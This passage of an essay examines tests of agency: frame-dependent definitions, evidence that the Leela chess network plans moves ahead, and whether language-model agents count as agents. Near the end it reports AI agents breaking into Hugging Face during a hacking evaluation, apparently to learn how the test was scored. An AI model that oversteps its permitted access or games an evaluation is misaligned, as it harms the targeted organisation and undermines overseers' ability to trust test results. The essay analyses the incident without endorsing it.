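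Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior choices about what to measure. They adopt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, divide it into four conditions, and argue that each requires such a choice.

We first have to decide where the system ends. When someone feels her way with a stick, we may count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. We also have to decide what counts as the source of an action. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall, but where a formal method draws this line depends on which causes we include in the model. Third, we have to decide which goals to take seriously. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" perfectly fits the goal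 of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock's behavior fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, we have to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule adapts in the sense that its outputs vary with its inputs, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes.

These choices explain several of the disagreements about the thermostat. It adapts to the temperature, which is enough for Powers, but its rule does not adapt to the heater, and Kenton and colleagues require that it does. The thermostat is not an agent by itself, but it is part of one if the boundary includes its designer.

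Abel and colleagues claim more than this when they call the choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. Speed is also relative to a frame, but once we agree to measure it relative to the road, a car is either doing 60 miles an hour or it isn't. The thermostat and the thermostat with its designer are two different systems, and a definite answer about each is possible. Some frames are also better than others. Attributing to a rock the goal of convincing people that it is a rock does not help anyone predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but leave open whether it is the right one.

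### Do chess networks look ahead?

None of these tests can distinguish a machine that considers its options from a table that lists the same moves. McCarthy's conjecture that a successful chess program must compare actions by their consequences was easy to believe when every strong program used search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a network that plays chess without search. It learned to approximate the judgements of a strong engine that does search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this network's strength as grandmaster level. Leela with its search switched off is at least as strong, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Such networks may rely on a huge number of rules of thumb, or they may have learned to look ahead internally.

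In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Leela. They studied a version with 109 million numbers set by training, arranged in 15 layers that process a position one after another. The network keeps separate calculations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can interfere with the calculations for one square at a time. They began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then gives checkmate. If we count each player's turn as one move, the checkmate is the third.

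The researchers first ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its calculations for one square, and inserted them into its calculations for the original position. If the network was only reacting to the present position, the square where the third move would land should not be especially important. Replacing the calculations for that square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

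They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. They set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They then blocked the components that seem to calculate what a piece could do after its third move. This had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles they tried.

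Finally, they trained a simple program to read the third move from Leela's internal calculations before Leela had played the first. It was right 92% of the time, but only 15% of the time with a copy of the network whose numbers were random, so the program was not solving the puzzles by itself.

This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But the puzzles were unusually hard and Leela had solved all of them, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

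Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of the fifth and even the seventh move in the same network, although the seventh was hard to read and seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. We would expect this if the network had been weighing both lines, but it might also happen if one habit took over when another lost its cue. The look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position. The network contained traces of the opponent's replies, but these had no significant direct effect.

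*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* includes a simpler example from another network. In one position, the network advances a pawn to trap a white rook that has a white pawn behind it. If we remove the white pawn, presumably giving the rook a way out, the network no longer chooses that move. It responds to a small change that matters only because of the moves that could follow.

A network may also work out a good line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned priors, roughly preferences acquired in training, override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

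The claim that Leela "considers options" is therefore partly justified, even with its search switched off. In some hard positions it represents what would follow from a move, and probably from more than one. Nobody has shown that it goes through its legal moves and compares them, as Stockfish does and as McCarthy's definition seems to require. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied was also trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, so it may have absorbed some of that search.

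### Language-model agents

In 2025, Frank Martela argued that some language-model agents have free will, based on one real program and one imaginary drone. The program, Voyager, uses a language model to play Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out, and corrects the code when it fails. The drone, Spitenik, is an assassin. Martela argues that we can make sense of what they do only by assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this *functional* free will, and does not claim that they are conscious or that they escape physical causation.

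Voyager is better evidence than an imaginary drone, which has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. Nobody can predict what Voyager will do next by going through the billions of numbers in its language model, but assuming "it is trying to make a pickaxe" helps. The comparison of agents and devices would probably favour Martela here. But other short descriptions are possible, such as "it is continuing the text in the way that a good player's notes would continue". The two descriptions predict the same behaviour unless following a good player's notes and making a pickaxe would require different actions.

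Kenton's test is easier to apply to a language-model agent than to most machines, because we can tell the agent about a change in ordinary words. Suppose an agent has to clear disk space without losing any files. Its "archive" command normally saves files and its "delete" command erases them. We swap the two commands and tell the agent. If it is trying to keep the files, it should now use "delete", whereas an agent repeating a familiar command would still use "archive" and erase them. An agent that used "delete" in 16 out of 20 trials would score about 0.19 on MacDermott's measure, the same as the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

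A language-model system can count as an agent under this test even after its training ends, because it can adapt to what it reads. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition for AI agents and adds that people who work on AI generally set much looser conditions for agency than those who study humans.

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test was scored. This motive suggests what could have prevented the attack, which we could not learn from a complete record of the agents' calculations, even though such a record would in principle account for every command without mentioning a motive. If the agents wanted to know how the scoring worked, publishing the scoring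 method beforehand should have removed much of their reason to break in, but it would have made little difference if they were after the answers to the test.

An explanation that supports such predictions is worth keeping, and List would count it as a reason to treat the agents as agents. Testing whether the prediction is true would still require repeating the test with the scoring method published.

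| Case | Better described as an agent or a device? | Does it adapt if its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Device | No |
| Thermostat | Borderline | No, unless we include its designer |
| Homing missile | Close to borderline | No |
| Chess engine | Probably an agent | Only if someone updates its rules of the game |
| Language-model agent | Agent, on long tasks | It can, if it reads about the change |
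| Human adult | Agent | Usually |

### Questions that these tests leave open

All these tests concern what a system does or how it processes information, so they could give the same results whether or not the system experiences anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* acknowledges this by describing Kenton's definition as functional and not phenomenal, meaning that it has nothing to do with what being the system is like. Those who believe that free will requires consciousness will need a different kind of evidence.

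The tests also cannot establish whose goal a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues point out that to measure how goal-directed an instruction-following agent is, we have to treat the instruction as part of its goal. An agent that does whatever its user asks could then get the maximum score, which is compatible with the view that all its goals are borrowed. Mele's two philosophers, Ann and Beth, would also score the same, although only Beth got her goals through brainwashing.

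Responsibility is even further from what the tests measure, because the mouse on the ice passes Kenton's test and we don't blame it for taking the cheese.
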